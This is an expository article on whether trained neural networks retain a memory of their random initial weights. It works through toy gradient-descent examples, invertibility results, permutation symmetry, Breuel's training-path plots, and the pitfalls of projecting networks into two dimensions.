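# Do trained neural networks retain a memory of their random starting weights?

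## What would it mean for a trained network to remember its starting weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights need starting values, and nearly everyone sets these at random. "Initialisation memory" is a metaphor for any dependence of the trained network on its starting weights. People often assume that training removes this dependence, so that the finished network reflects only its data, its architecture (how many units it has and how they connect) and its training objective. The question is whether another random draw of starting weights, with all else equal, would have produced a different network, and in what respect it would differ.

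### Weights, seeds and steps

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

The loss is a single number for how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Its gradient gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises with that weight, and gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

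$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Most training sets are too large to use whole at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the loss on a small batch of examples, takes a step, then moves to the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero by multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay.

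Starting weights have to be random because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical gradients at every step and never learn different jobs. One common rule, He initialisation, draws each weight from a bell curve around zero with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule. For a unit with 512 inputs, the typical size of a starting weight is about 1/16. The initialisation scale sets this typical size. Doubling every starting weight doubles the scale without changing the pattern of values.

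Computers produce random numbers with a generator whose whole output depends on one number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same starting weights. The order of the batches is also random. Whether it has its own seed or shares the one that set the weights matters a lot for any experiment on memory.

### Two weights and one equation

The smallest example has two weights. Let the network's output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and let the training set hold a single example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. The weights then fit the data whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, which is a whole line of solutions. With the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, the gradient is the same number for both weights, namely $w_1+w_2-2$. Every step therefore subtracts the same amount from each, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes. At a learning rate of 0.1, two runs go like this:

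| Step | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | (2.9, −0.1) |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.36) | (2.82, −0.18) |
| 10 | (0.893, 0.893) | (2.554, −0.446) |
| limit | (1, 1) | (2.5, −0.5) |

Both runs end with a perfect fit. Training has erased the starting sum and kept the starting difference in full.

The same thing happens in any linear regression with more weights than examples. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step ends at the sum of two parts. One is the smallest weight vector that fits the data, which is the same for every start. The other is the component of the starting weights in directions the data do not constrain, which training leaves unchanged. For the start at (3, 0), the parts are (1, 1) and (1.5, −1.5), which add up to (2.5, −0.5). In geometric terms, training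 with infinitely small steps reaches the solution closest to the starting weights (*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, 2022).

A second training example, requiring the input (1, −1) to give 0, would erase this memory. It forces $w_1-w_2$ to be 0, so only the weights (1, 1) fit both examples, and both runs end there. The memory in this example therefore depends on having more weights than the data determine. Large networks usually have many more, but they are not linear, and the quantities that idealised training conserves in them are more complicated than a difference between two weights.

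Weight decay removes the memory without any new data. At each step it multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the gradient of the loss does not counteract this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, the factor is 0.999, so a starting difference of 3 shrinks to about 1.1 after 1,000 steps and to about 0.0001 after 10,000. Decay also slightly reduces the sum, which settles at 1.99 instead of 2. Both runs now finish at nearly the same point, with a smaller gap between them if they train for longer.

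### Four things that "memory" can mean

The endpoints (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) are different weights, but they give the same output for any input whose two coordinates are equal. For example, both give 8 for the input (4, 4). For the input (1, 0), the first gives 1 and the second gives 2.5. Someone who tested only inputs with equal coordinates would therefore find memory in the weights but not in the predictions.

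Something similar happens in real networks. In MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so their value is zero. A weight that connects one of these pixels to a hidden unit is always multiplied by zero during training, so it receives no gradient. Unless weight decay shrinks it, the weight keeps its starting value. It also has no effect on the output for any image where that pixel is black.

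Two networks can also have the same accuracy but make different predictions. If each gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, they may fail on the same 50 images, or on two separate sets of 50, in which case they disagree about 100 images. The starting weights could therefore determine which images a network gets wrong without affecting how many. But if two networks score differently on the same test set, they must differ in some predictions, and therefore in their weights. A trace of the starting weights in the accuracy thus requires a trace in both the predictions and the trained weights, so an experiment that finds none in the accuracy provides little evidence about the trained weights.

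Published definitions differ in what they measure. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measure initialisation memory by how much test accuracy changes with the initialisation scale. They train networks at 25 scales with 10 seeds each, average the test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, and subtract the lowest average from the highest. Averaging over seeds removes the effect of individual draws of the starting weights, so the measure can be zero for a training recipe even if every seed still leaves its own pattern of errors. They track the overall size of the trained weights separately, which is sensible because two networks of equal accuracy may have weights of very different size.

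The remaining sense of memory is identifiability, which is whether the seed can be determined from the trained network. This doesn't always coincide with the other senses. Accuracy on 10,000 test images can take only 10,001 values, so it could never identify one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, however strongly it depended on the starting weights. But weights that don't affect the predictions may reveal the seed. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports one case in which a language model recovered a small network's seed from 833 values that training had left unchanged.

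Even a faint resemblance between the starting and trained weights can identify the seed, because a short seed generates a long list of weights. Anyone with a candidate seed can regenerate that list and compare it with the trained weights, and faint resemblances add up over many weights. Two unrelated lists of a million random numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.001 in magnitude. A true correlation of 0.01 would be ten times that, which is enough to pick the right seed from a list of candidates but far too weak to reconstruct any single starting weight.

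### Reordered units and the distance between networks

The obvious way to compare two trained networks is to measure the distance between them in weight space, where each axis is one weight and each network is a single point. Permutation symmetry makes this distance hard to interpret. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, usually moves the network to a different point in weight space, but the network still computes the same function.

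Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4, and the second has 3 and 2. With the incoming weights listed first, the network is the point (1, 3, 4, 2). Swapping the two units gives (3, 1, 2, 4). These points represent the same function, even though they are 4 apart and the first is only about 5.5 from zero. In matrix form, the swap reorders the rows of one layer's weights and the columns of the next layer's, and the two reorderings cancel.

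A layer with $d$ hidden units has $d!$ such copies ($d$ factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $d$), one for each ordering of its units, and the counts for separate layers multiply (*Model Merging*, 2026). One layer of 512 units has more than $10^{1166}$. Every best setting of the weights is therefore one of that many equally good settings, and *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) starts from this fact. Two runs from different random starts have no reason to end near the same copy. *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) concludes that distance alone is not a meaningful comparison, and proposes reporting both the distance after a search for the best reordering and the number of swaps that reordering needed.

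In high dimensions, two independent random draws from the same bell curve are almost at right angles to each other, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times the length of either. Two networks with independently drawn starting weights are that far apart before training begins. If they are still far apart afterwards, this may only mean that neither has moved much.

A network can be compared directly with its own starting weights because each unit keeps its number throughout a run. We can therefore ask how much of weight 17's starting value remains at the end. Comparisons between runs are harder because similar hidden units may appear in a different order. One way around this is to compare the networks' outputs. *On the Convergence of SGD Training of Neural Networks* (Breuel, 2015) represents each network as a point in prediction space, given by its outputs on a fixed set of 1,000 test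 images. Reordering the hidden units does not move that point. However, two networks with the same outputs on those images may still have quite different weights, and may behave differently on other images.

### Information that exists and information that anyone can recover

Training might destroy the information about a network's starting weights, or it might preserve that information in a form that nobody can read back. Gradient descent provably destroys none of it when the steps are small and the arithmetic is exact.

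The proof takes two lines, and Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, needed it for a different purpose. Let $C$ be the maximum curvature of the loss, meaning that the gradients at two points never differ by more than $C$ times the distance between the points. Suppose that two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\varphi$, arrive at the same place after one step. Then

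$$\theta-\varphi = \eta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta)-\nabla L(\varphi)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\theta-\varphi\| \le \eta C\,\|\theta-\varphi\|.$$

If $\eta C$ is below 1, this can hold only when $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are the same, so a step never takes different weights to the same point. Lee and colleagues also show that every point has a predecessor, so the step has an exact inverse. A run of SGD is a sequence of such steps, each using the loss of its own batch. Someone who knew the batches and their order could in principle recover the initialisation from the final weights by inverting the steps one at a time.

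This is consistent with the two-weight example, because training erases the starting sum there only in the limit. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the excess of the sum over 2 by 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 recovers the previous excess. After 100 steps from (3, 0), the excess is about $2\times10^{-10}$. In exact arithmetic, that still determines the starting sum, but the usual 32-bit number format cannot record so small an amount in a weight near 2.5. The starting difference between the two weights can still be read directly from their trained values.

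The argument fails when the steps are too large. In the two-weight example, $C$ is 2, so the limit on the learning rate is 0.5. At exactly 0.5, a single step removes the whole excess and takes both (3, 0) and (4, 1) to (2.5, −0.5), so the starting weights can't be recovered from the result.

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* that, for a broad class of networks, this kind of collapse is impossible at almost every learning rate. At those rates, no step can map a region of starting points with positive volume to a set with zero volume. Their result matters because the two-line proof requires a finite maximum curvature. Deep ReLU networks with the usual classification loss don't have one, so that proof doesn't cover them at any learning rate.

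The theorem does not rule out folding, in which a step sends separate points to the same place without flattening any region. One of the paper's illustrations shows this. The network has one weight $\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^4-3\theta^2+8$ between −2 and 2 and $\theta^2$ outside that range. At a learning rate of 0.5, every start outside that range goes to 0 in one step. At 0.25 no region collapses like this, but a start at 2.4 and a start near 0.506 both step to 1.2. No calculation can determine from the 1.2 alone which of the two was the start.

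Running training backwards also requires the order of the data, because each step back needs the gradient from the batch that produced the step forward. A file of finished weights does not normally include that order. Even with everything else in hand, rounding spoils the reversal. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, used SGD with momentum, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients. This is reversible in exact arithmetic if the final value of that average is also known, but in ordinary computer arithmetic, they write, the procedure "fails utterly". Every forward step multiplies the average by a number below 1, such as 0.9, and drops its last digits. Every backward step divides by the same number and magnifies the error. With 0.9, the error grows nearly 38,000-fold over 100 steps. They fixed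 this by storing the lost digits during training, which works but has to be set up before training starts.

The invertibility proof therefore doesn't show whether a training recipe leaves a detectable trace of the starting weights. Even weight decay is reversible in exact arithmetic, since dividing by 0.999 undoes multiplying by 0.999. The proof holds whether the recipe leaves the starting weights easy to detect or shrinks their trace below the last recorded digit, so only measurement can distinguish the two cases.

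### The comparison that a claim of memory needs

If two networks trained from different random starts end up far apart, the distance between them is not enough to show memory of those starts. The two runs probably also saw their batches in different orders, and the order alone may have kept the networks apart. A strong resemblance between trained networks is weak evidence of memory too, because networks that learn from the same data will resemble each other whatever their starts.

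To show that trained networks retain a memory of their starting weights, we need to compare two kinds of network pairs. In one kind, the two networks share their starting weights but see the training data in different orders. In the other, both the starting weights and the data order differ. If the starting weights matter, pairs that share them must be more alike than pairs that don't. Suppose networks with different starting weights disagree on 3% of test images. If networks with the same starting weights disagree on only 1%, that is a sign of memory in their predictions, but if they also disagree on 3%, there is no such sign.

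The design requires separate seeds for the weights and the batches, but plenty of code uses one seed for both. In one of the experiments by Maclaurin and colleagues, for instance, each random seed determined both the initial weights and the batches. That was harmless for their purpose, but nobody could use such runs to distinguish an effect of the starting weights from an effect of the batch order.

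Two networks trained from the same starting weights can end up more alike than unrelated networks without being close to each other. Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same start on identical batches, changing as little as one weight in one network near the beginning of training. The pairs still reliably reached separate solutions. A test for memory of the starting weights must therefore compare pairs that share a start with pairs that don't.

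Networks trained from the same starting weights also start with the same numbering of their hidden units. Raw distance in weight space will tend to be smaller between them than between networks with different starts for that reason alone. The shared numbering is a real trace of the start in the weights, but it is not evidence that the start affected what the networks compute. To show that a network's starting weights can be identified from its trained weights, the trained weights must match their own initialisation better than they match many decoys, which are other random draws at the same scale.

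Differences in accuracy need to be compared with what chance would produce. The spread, meaning the highest average accuracy minus the lowest, can never be negative, and noise will make it positive even if the start has no effect. The main experiment of Das and colleagues used 25 scales with 10 seeds at each. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across seeds, chance alone would produce a spread of nearly 0.4 points.

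## What did the first pictures of training paths show?

Breuel plotted networks in prediction space in 2015 to find out whether SGD gets trapped in local minima. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change raises the loss, although a much lower loss may exist elsewhere. Its basin is the region from which descent leads to it. If bad local minima were common, the random start would determine which basin a network fell into and how well it could ever perform.

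Many researchers believed something like this. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues reported that people often attributed the difficulty of training to the large number of local minima. Some standard techniques rested on the same idea. Momentum was supposed to carry a network over small dips, and a falling learning rate was supposed to let it settle first into large basins and then into smaller ones inside them.

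Breuel drew three predictions from the belief. At a fixed learning rate, SGD should improve until its steps are too large for the basin it is in, then wander inside that basin. The basins should divide weight space into separate regions. Several starting points should lead into the same basin.

### Earlier evidence

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues had drawn similar pictures before him, in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They trained 100 networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, half starting from random weights and half from weights already trained without labels. They placed the networks in prediction space, using the test images, and projected the result into two dimensions. The paths moved together for about seven epochs, then spread apart and never came close again. Erhan and colleagues concluded that each path had entered its own "apparent local minimum",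 a place where SGD makes no further noticeable progress.

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, came to a different view by measuring the loss along straight lines in weight space. They found no serious obstacle on the line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights in most of the models they tried. The line between two networks trained with different seeds did cross a barrier of higher loss. They thought the two solutions were equally good and differed in how each had broken the symmetry between its units. They suggested that the main difficulty in training was probably noise in the gradient and poor conditioning, which means the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others.

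### A hundred networks on one page

Breuel's networks had one hidden layer of 100 units, which gives about 79,500 weights for MNIST's 784 pixels and ten digits. He first deskewed the digits (straightened the ones that lean). His companion note, *The Effects of Hyperparameters on SGD Training of Neural Networks* (2015), explains that without this step, a comparison of architectures might mostly measure how well each one learns to deskew.

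He trained 100 networks for 20 epochs and described each one in two ways. The first was its point in prediction space, which takes 10,000 numbers (ten outputs for each of the 1,000 test images). The second was the digit it chose for each image. He then used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page so that their distances match the original distances as closely as possible. His captions call the result "parameter space", but he plotted predictions.

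In the plot of all 20 epochs, the networks start scattered and move closer together. Their initial outputs are all close to 0.5, but their choices of digit differ widely because tiny differences determine which of the ten outputs is largest.

Breuel then plotted only the later epochs. Each network formed a separate clump and looked stuck in its own minimum, but he argued that the clumps were paths moving slowly towards the centre, seen end on. When he plotted only a few networks, the paths separated into long strands, all still moving towards roughly the same region. The plot of digit choices looked the same.

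The longest run followed two networks from epoch 50 to epoch 500 at a learning rate of 5. That rate is very high; in the companion note, Breuel found that networks of this type diverged above 10. By the end, the training error was 0.15%, or about 90 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Both networks were still moving, ever more slowly, and the gap between them was large compared with their steps. Breuel wrote that both retained a memory of their initial weights.

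He also compared updates on single examples with updates on batches of 100. Batches gave a smoother path at first, but progress was similar and both paths became smooth later. He saw no sign that single-example updates had been bouncing around in small minima that batches could smooth over.

None of the three predicted patterns appeared: no network settled into a random walk, no boundaries between basins showed up, and no group of networks collected in a basin of its own. Breuel limited the conclusion to large networks, since very small ones do get stuck on problems such as XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) later gave datasets that produce very poor local minima, so their absence from his plots does not generalize to all networks and datasets.

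### Did the paths share a destination?

The paths never met, but Breuel inferred from their direction that training was heading for "a common final minimum", as the text of the preprint puts it. He is more careful in his caption to the 500-epoch plot, where he writes that the two networks "never reach a local minimum, common or otherwise".

Paths can approach each other without ending at the same point. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the two runs start 3 apart. The distance falls to 2.72 after one step and 2.52 after two, and it keeps falling at every step, but it never drops below 2.12 because the runs end at different solutions. Someone who saw only the first few steps might reasonably have expected the runs to meet.

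Convergence in prediction space calls for further caution because accuracy alone forces networks together. Two untrained networks that choose among ten digits at random disagree on about 90% of the images, while two networks that each get 99% right can disagree on at most 2%. Any networks that learn the task well must therefore converge in a plot of digit choices, wherever their weights are. The same is true in a plot of outputs if the outputs approach the correct values. So the early convergence in Breuel's plots mostly shows the networks learning to read digits. The gap that remained at the end is more interesting because accuracy doesn't explain it.

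Erhan and colleagues' pictures don't entirely agree with his, either. In one of their plots, the networks that started from random weights became less alike as training went on. Erhan and colleagues used networks with an extra hidden layer and flattened the data with different methods, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

### A model with a thousand coordinates

Breuel was puzzled that a trace of the starting weights could last so long while the error fell so far, so he built a toy model, with no network or data, to see how this might happen. The goal is to bring a vector $\theta$ of 1,000 random numbers to zero, and the loss is $\|\theta\|^2$, the sum of the squares of its coordinates. Each step picks one coordinate at random and multiplies it by 0.9.

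Suppose the process runs for 100,000 steps. If every coordinate is equally likely to be chosen, each is chosen about 100 times and shrinks to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of its starting value. Different starting vectors therefore end practically at zero, so the plotted paths converge to a single point.

In the other version, the chance of picking coordinate $i$ is proportional to $1/i$. This is Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in text: the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The outcomes now differ greatly between coordinates.

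| Coordinate | Average number of picks | Share of starting value left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,359 | less than $10^{-600}$ |
| 10 | 1,336 | about $10^{-61}$ |
| 100 | 134 | 0.0000008 |
| 500 | 27 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.24 |

The last coordinate keeps about a quarter of its starting value, and several hundred others keep more than a tenth of theirs. Paths from different starting vectors move toward the same point but stay visibly apart for a long time, much as they do in the pictures of real networks.

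Neither version completely erases the starting point, because multiplying a coordinate by 0.9 never changes its sign. The versions differ in how long its trace stays large enough to see.

The toy model does not fully explain how Breuel's networks combined very low error with clear separation. Its loss is the squared distance from the one solution that all runs share, so two runs cannot both have a tiny loss and still be far apart. In the Zipf version, the loss after 100,000 steps is still about 2% of its starting value. For runs to have very low error and stay clearly separated, the slow coordinates must also have little effect on the loss.

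### Steep and flat directions

A quadratic bowl has this property. Let $x_i$ be the distance from the minimum in direction $i$, and let $h_i$ be the curvature in that direction, which measures how quickly the slope increases with distance. The loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\sum_i h_i x_i^2 .$$

The gradient in direction $i$ is $h_i x_i$, so a step at learning rate $\eta$ takes $x_i$ to $x_i - \eta h_i x_i$. After $t$ steps,

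$$x_i(t) = (1-\eta h_i)^t\, x_i(0).$$

Each direction shrinks at its own rate and ignores the others. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives this formula and illustrates it with curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.5, the shares of the starting distance that survive are:

| Curvature | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | about $10^{-30}$ | about $10^{-151}$ |
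| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.006 | about $10^{-11}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

If all three distances start at 1, the loss falls nearly 17,000-fold in 500 steps, yet the flattest direction still has 8% of its starting distance to cover. Moving along a flat direction hardly changes the loss, so the gradient along it is small and progress is slow. This is how a network can have a low loss and still be far from the weights another run has reached.

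A higher learning rate helps only up to a point. If $\eta h$ exceeds 2 in any direction, the distance from the minimum in that direction grows at every step, so the direction with the largest curvature limits the rate for all of them. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest then determines how many steps it takes to remove the effect of the starting weights.

The two-weight network fits the same formula. Training erased the starting sum of its weights, where the curvature is 2, and kept their starting difference, where the curvature is 0. In a run of finite length, a very small curvature is hard to distinguish from zero, so 500 epochs were not enough to show whether the paths of Breuel's two networks would ever have met.

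There is good evidence that trained networks have both steep and very flat directions. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which most curvatures are near zero and a small fraction are much larger. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) lists all the curvatures for five small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) with 4,611 weights each. Most of the curvature is concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 directions, and the rest declines smoothly over nine orders of magnitude. In a fixed bowl with that range, weights would keep at least 99.8% of their starting distance from the minimum along a direction with a billionth of the greatest curvature, even after a million steps at the highest stable learning rate. Real curvatures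 change during training, so this number is only a rough guide.

### Is training really many separate problems?

Breuel's tentative explanation was that a network solves many nearly unrelated problems rather than one. The weights that distinguish a 4 from a 9, for example, have little to do with those that distinguish a 0 from an 8. On this account, the network improves on each problem at a rate that depends on how often relevant examples turn up, so the weights for rare problems keep their starting values longest.

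In one simple model of language, the link between rarity and flatness is exact. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone, with a squared loss. The problem splits into independent parts, and the curvature for a word's weights equals that word's frequency. At the learning rate they analysed, and with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, the error for the $k$-th most common word is multiplied by $1-1/k$ at each step. The 10,000th most common word therefore keeps 37% of its error after 10,000 steps. They started all weights at zero, but the same factor would apply to a random starting value.

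They also proved that Zipf's law is the worst case for gradient descent. Doubling the vocabulary nearly doubles the number of steps needed to cut the excess loss to a tenth. When frequencies fall off faster than $1/k$, the number of steps doesn't depend on vocabulary size once the vocabulary is large. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount at each step and serves as a simple stand-in for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. On Zipf data, the number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, so some of the slowness comes from plain gradient descent and not from the data.

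In networks with hidden layers, the subproblems are less independent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small tasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Each task was to tell whether two particular bits of the input were the same. The network learned each task rather suddenly, but at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. It tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, as Breuel would have expected, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. But when some tasks built on the answers to others, the order also depended on what the network had already learned.

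Tasks can also compete for the same units. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), frequent tasks take up a network's limited width before rare ones get any. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found that the speed at which the loss falls depends on the statistics of the data when a network learns features one after another, but hardly depends on them when features have to share units. These experiments examined the order and speed of learning, not how much of the starting weights survived. They make unequal rates of learning a plausible cause of slow forgetting in general, though the description "largely independent" was probably too strong.

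It is harder to say whether this was the cause in Breuel's own networks. He chose Zipf's law for the toy model and did not measure anything like it in MNIST. The ten digits in MNIST are about equally common, so any large imbalance would have to come from unusual ways of writing a digit, which is possible, but he didn't count them.

The outputs and loss function could also explain the slowdown. His networks had sigmoid outputs, which squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the companion note pairs such outputs with a squared error. The gradient at the output is then proportional to $(y-t)\,y(1-y)$, where $y$ is the output and $t$ the target. For a target of 1, the size of this product is 0.125 at an output of 0.5, but about 0.0001 at 0.99. If he used the same loss here, well-fitted examples would barely change the weights, and two networks could slow down while far apart even if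 they learned all subproblems at the same rate.

### What the experiment left out

Breuel showed one small architecture on one easy dataset. He thought the results were consistent with other large networks and other data, but left that to be verified. In his companion note, he warns that MNIST may not represent other problems, since it has few classes, all equally common, and its preparation removes most geometric variation. The preprint also reports no distances. Readers can see that the two networks are far apart relative to their steps, but can't tell how many images they classify differently or whether that number was still falling at epoch 500.

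The more serious omission is that no two networks shared a starting point. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) tested a shared starting point a few months later, using a larger network of 819,557 weights on MNIST. Lipton gave five copies the same starting weights, trained each on a different shuffle of the data for 200 epochs, and found that the difference in data order was enough to leave them far apart in weight space. The same happened when he trained one network for 10 epochs, to a training error of about 1%, before copying it.

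Lipton measured weights and Breuel measured predictions, so their results are not directly comparable. Lipton also trained five networks from different starts, but he gave no figures showing whether they ended further apart than the five that shared a start. Still, his result removes the simplest argument for memory in Breuel's pictures, because the order of the digits alone might have kept the two networks apart for 450 epochs.

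## How far can pictures of training paths be trusted?

Breuel's main plots represent each network's 10,000 outputs as a single point in two dimensions. This reduction loses information, so some features of the plots may come from the drawing method. Breuel concluded that the networks stayed apart and that they were heading for a common centre, but the first conclusion is much safer than the second.

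### Three ways to flatten a path

Multidimensional scaling works from distances alone. One hundred networks with a snapshot at each of 20 epochs make 2,000 points and about 2 million pairs. The method starts by computing the distance $d_{ij}$ for every pair. It then places 2,000 points on a page in some trial layout and measures the distances $\hat d_{ij}$ between them there. A common version shifts the points, a little at a time, to reduce the total error

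$$\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij}\right)^2,$$

and stops when no small shift helps. The axes have no meaning of their own, since rotating the page leaves every distance the same. Any single distance can come out too long or too short, because a better fit for some pairs makes the fit worse for others.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the coordinates of the points, subtracts their average, and finds the straight line along which they are most spread out. Each further line is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. Spread usually means variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so each line (or component) accounts for a definite share of the total. Plotting only the first two coordinates can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Two networks that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore at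 least that far apart in reality, but two that overlap may differ greatly in directions the plot leaves out. A learned projection in *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) needs less memory than PCA but aims to minimise the same error, so it can hide the same kind of difference.

t-SNE mostly preserves neighbourhoods. It converts the distances from each point into probabilities of picking every other point as a neighbour, then arranges the page to give similar probabilities. Since it adjusts the meaning of "near" to how crowded each region is, the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters tell the reader very little. Erhan and colleagues used t-SNE for the plot in which their paths split after seven epochs. The plot is reasonable evidence that snapshots from the same run stayed neighbours, but not of how far apart the runs went.

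### Eight networks that are equally far apart

At most three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another. The corners of a square come close, but its diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. In a space with thousands of dimensions, thousands of points can be equally far apart, and networks with independent random weights are very nearly equally far apart.

Suppose eight networks are all exactly 1 apart. We could draw them as a ring of eight, or as a ring of seven with one in the middle. With each layout at its best size, the total squared error in the distances is 2.73 for the ring of eight and 2.66 for the ring with a centre, so multidimensional scaling would rank the second layout higher. In that layout, the middle network is 0.67 from each of the others, neighbours on the ring are 0.58 apart, and the networks farthest from each other are 1.31 apart. A reader would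 see one central network with seven around it, although all eight are interchangeable.

The number of networks in a plot also matters when the networks move. Suppose every network moves the same way along one shared direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and keeps a fixed offset of length 1 in a direction of its own. Any two networks are 1.41 apart at every step.

With two networks, PCA correctly shows this as two parallel lines 1.41 apart. With 100 networks, the shared movement accounts for half of the variance, and the offsets are spread over 99 directions, each accounting for about 0.5%. The plot can show only one of those 99 directions, so two networks typically appear about 0.14 apart, a tenth of the true distance, and the 100 separate paths look like one thick path.

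The most credible feature of Breuel's pictures is the gap between the two networks he followed to epoch 500, because a flat plot can show both one gap and one main direction of movement. The common centre in his plots of 100 networks is much less credible. Any layout of 100 points has a middle, and a good layout of equally distant points may well put some of them there. Multidimensional scaling has no viewing direction, so it can't support his interpretation that he was looking down on converging paths. The long strands that appeared when he plotted fewer networks are roughly what we would expect from the example, since the two axes then have fewer gaps to show alongside the movement.

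### Weights or predictions?

Permutation symmetry is another problem for plots of weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) applied PCA to the weights of several hundred small networks that had learned from text of different periods. The points clustered by seed at first, but mainly by the period of the training data after the hidden units were put in matching order. The paper attributes the seed clusters to the numbering of the units.

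The second picture doesn't show that the seed had stopped mattering, because its three main components account for only about 11% of the variance. The other 89% could contain large differences between seeds.

Whether clusters appear can also depend on the method's settings. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared weights from SGD with weights from BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. Kernel PCA, which transforms the weights nonlinearly before applying PCA, separated the two groups clearly in one form but not in two others. Ordinary PCA did not separate them either. The groups may well differ, but seeing only one of these plots would mislead a reader about how obvious the difference is.

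A plot of predictions avoids the numbering problem and allows comparisons between architectures, but it misses any trace of the starting weights that doesn't affect the outputs.

### Random walks draw the same curves

PCA plots of a single training run tend to show a smooth, gently bending curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a purely random walk gives the same kind of curve, so the shape alone is not evidence that the network followed a valley and then turned into another one.

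They considered a walk in which every step is random and independent of the rest:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t .$$

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are all nearly at right angles to each other. The inner product of the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps then comes almost entirely from the steps they share, so it depends only on the smaller of $s$ and $t$. PCA uses only these inner products, so it gives almost the same result for every such walk.

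For a long walk of $n$ steps, the result is a set of cosines. The coordinate on component $k$ and that component's share of the variance are

$$\text{PC}_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

Plotting one cosine against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates horizontally at one rate and vertically at another. The first two components trace a parabola, because $\cos 2a = 2\cos^2 a - 1$. The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that it matched these predictions very closely.

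The parabola bends in the middle, but the walk itself doesn't change there. Every step takes it in a new direction, and its distance from the start keeps growing as the square root of the number of steps. Two unrelated walks, plotted with separate PCAs, also give the same parabola, possibly mirrored. Similar plots of two training runs are therefore no evidence that the runs took similar routes.

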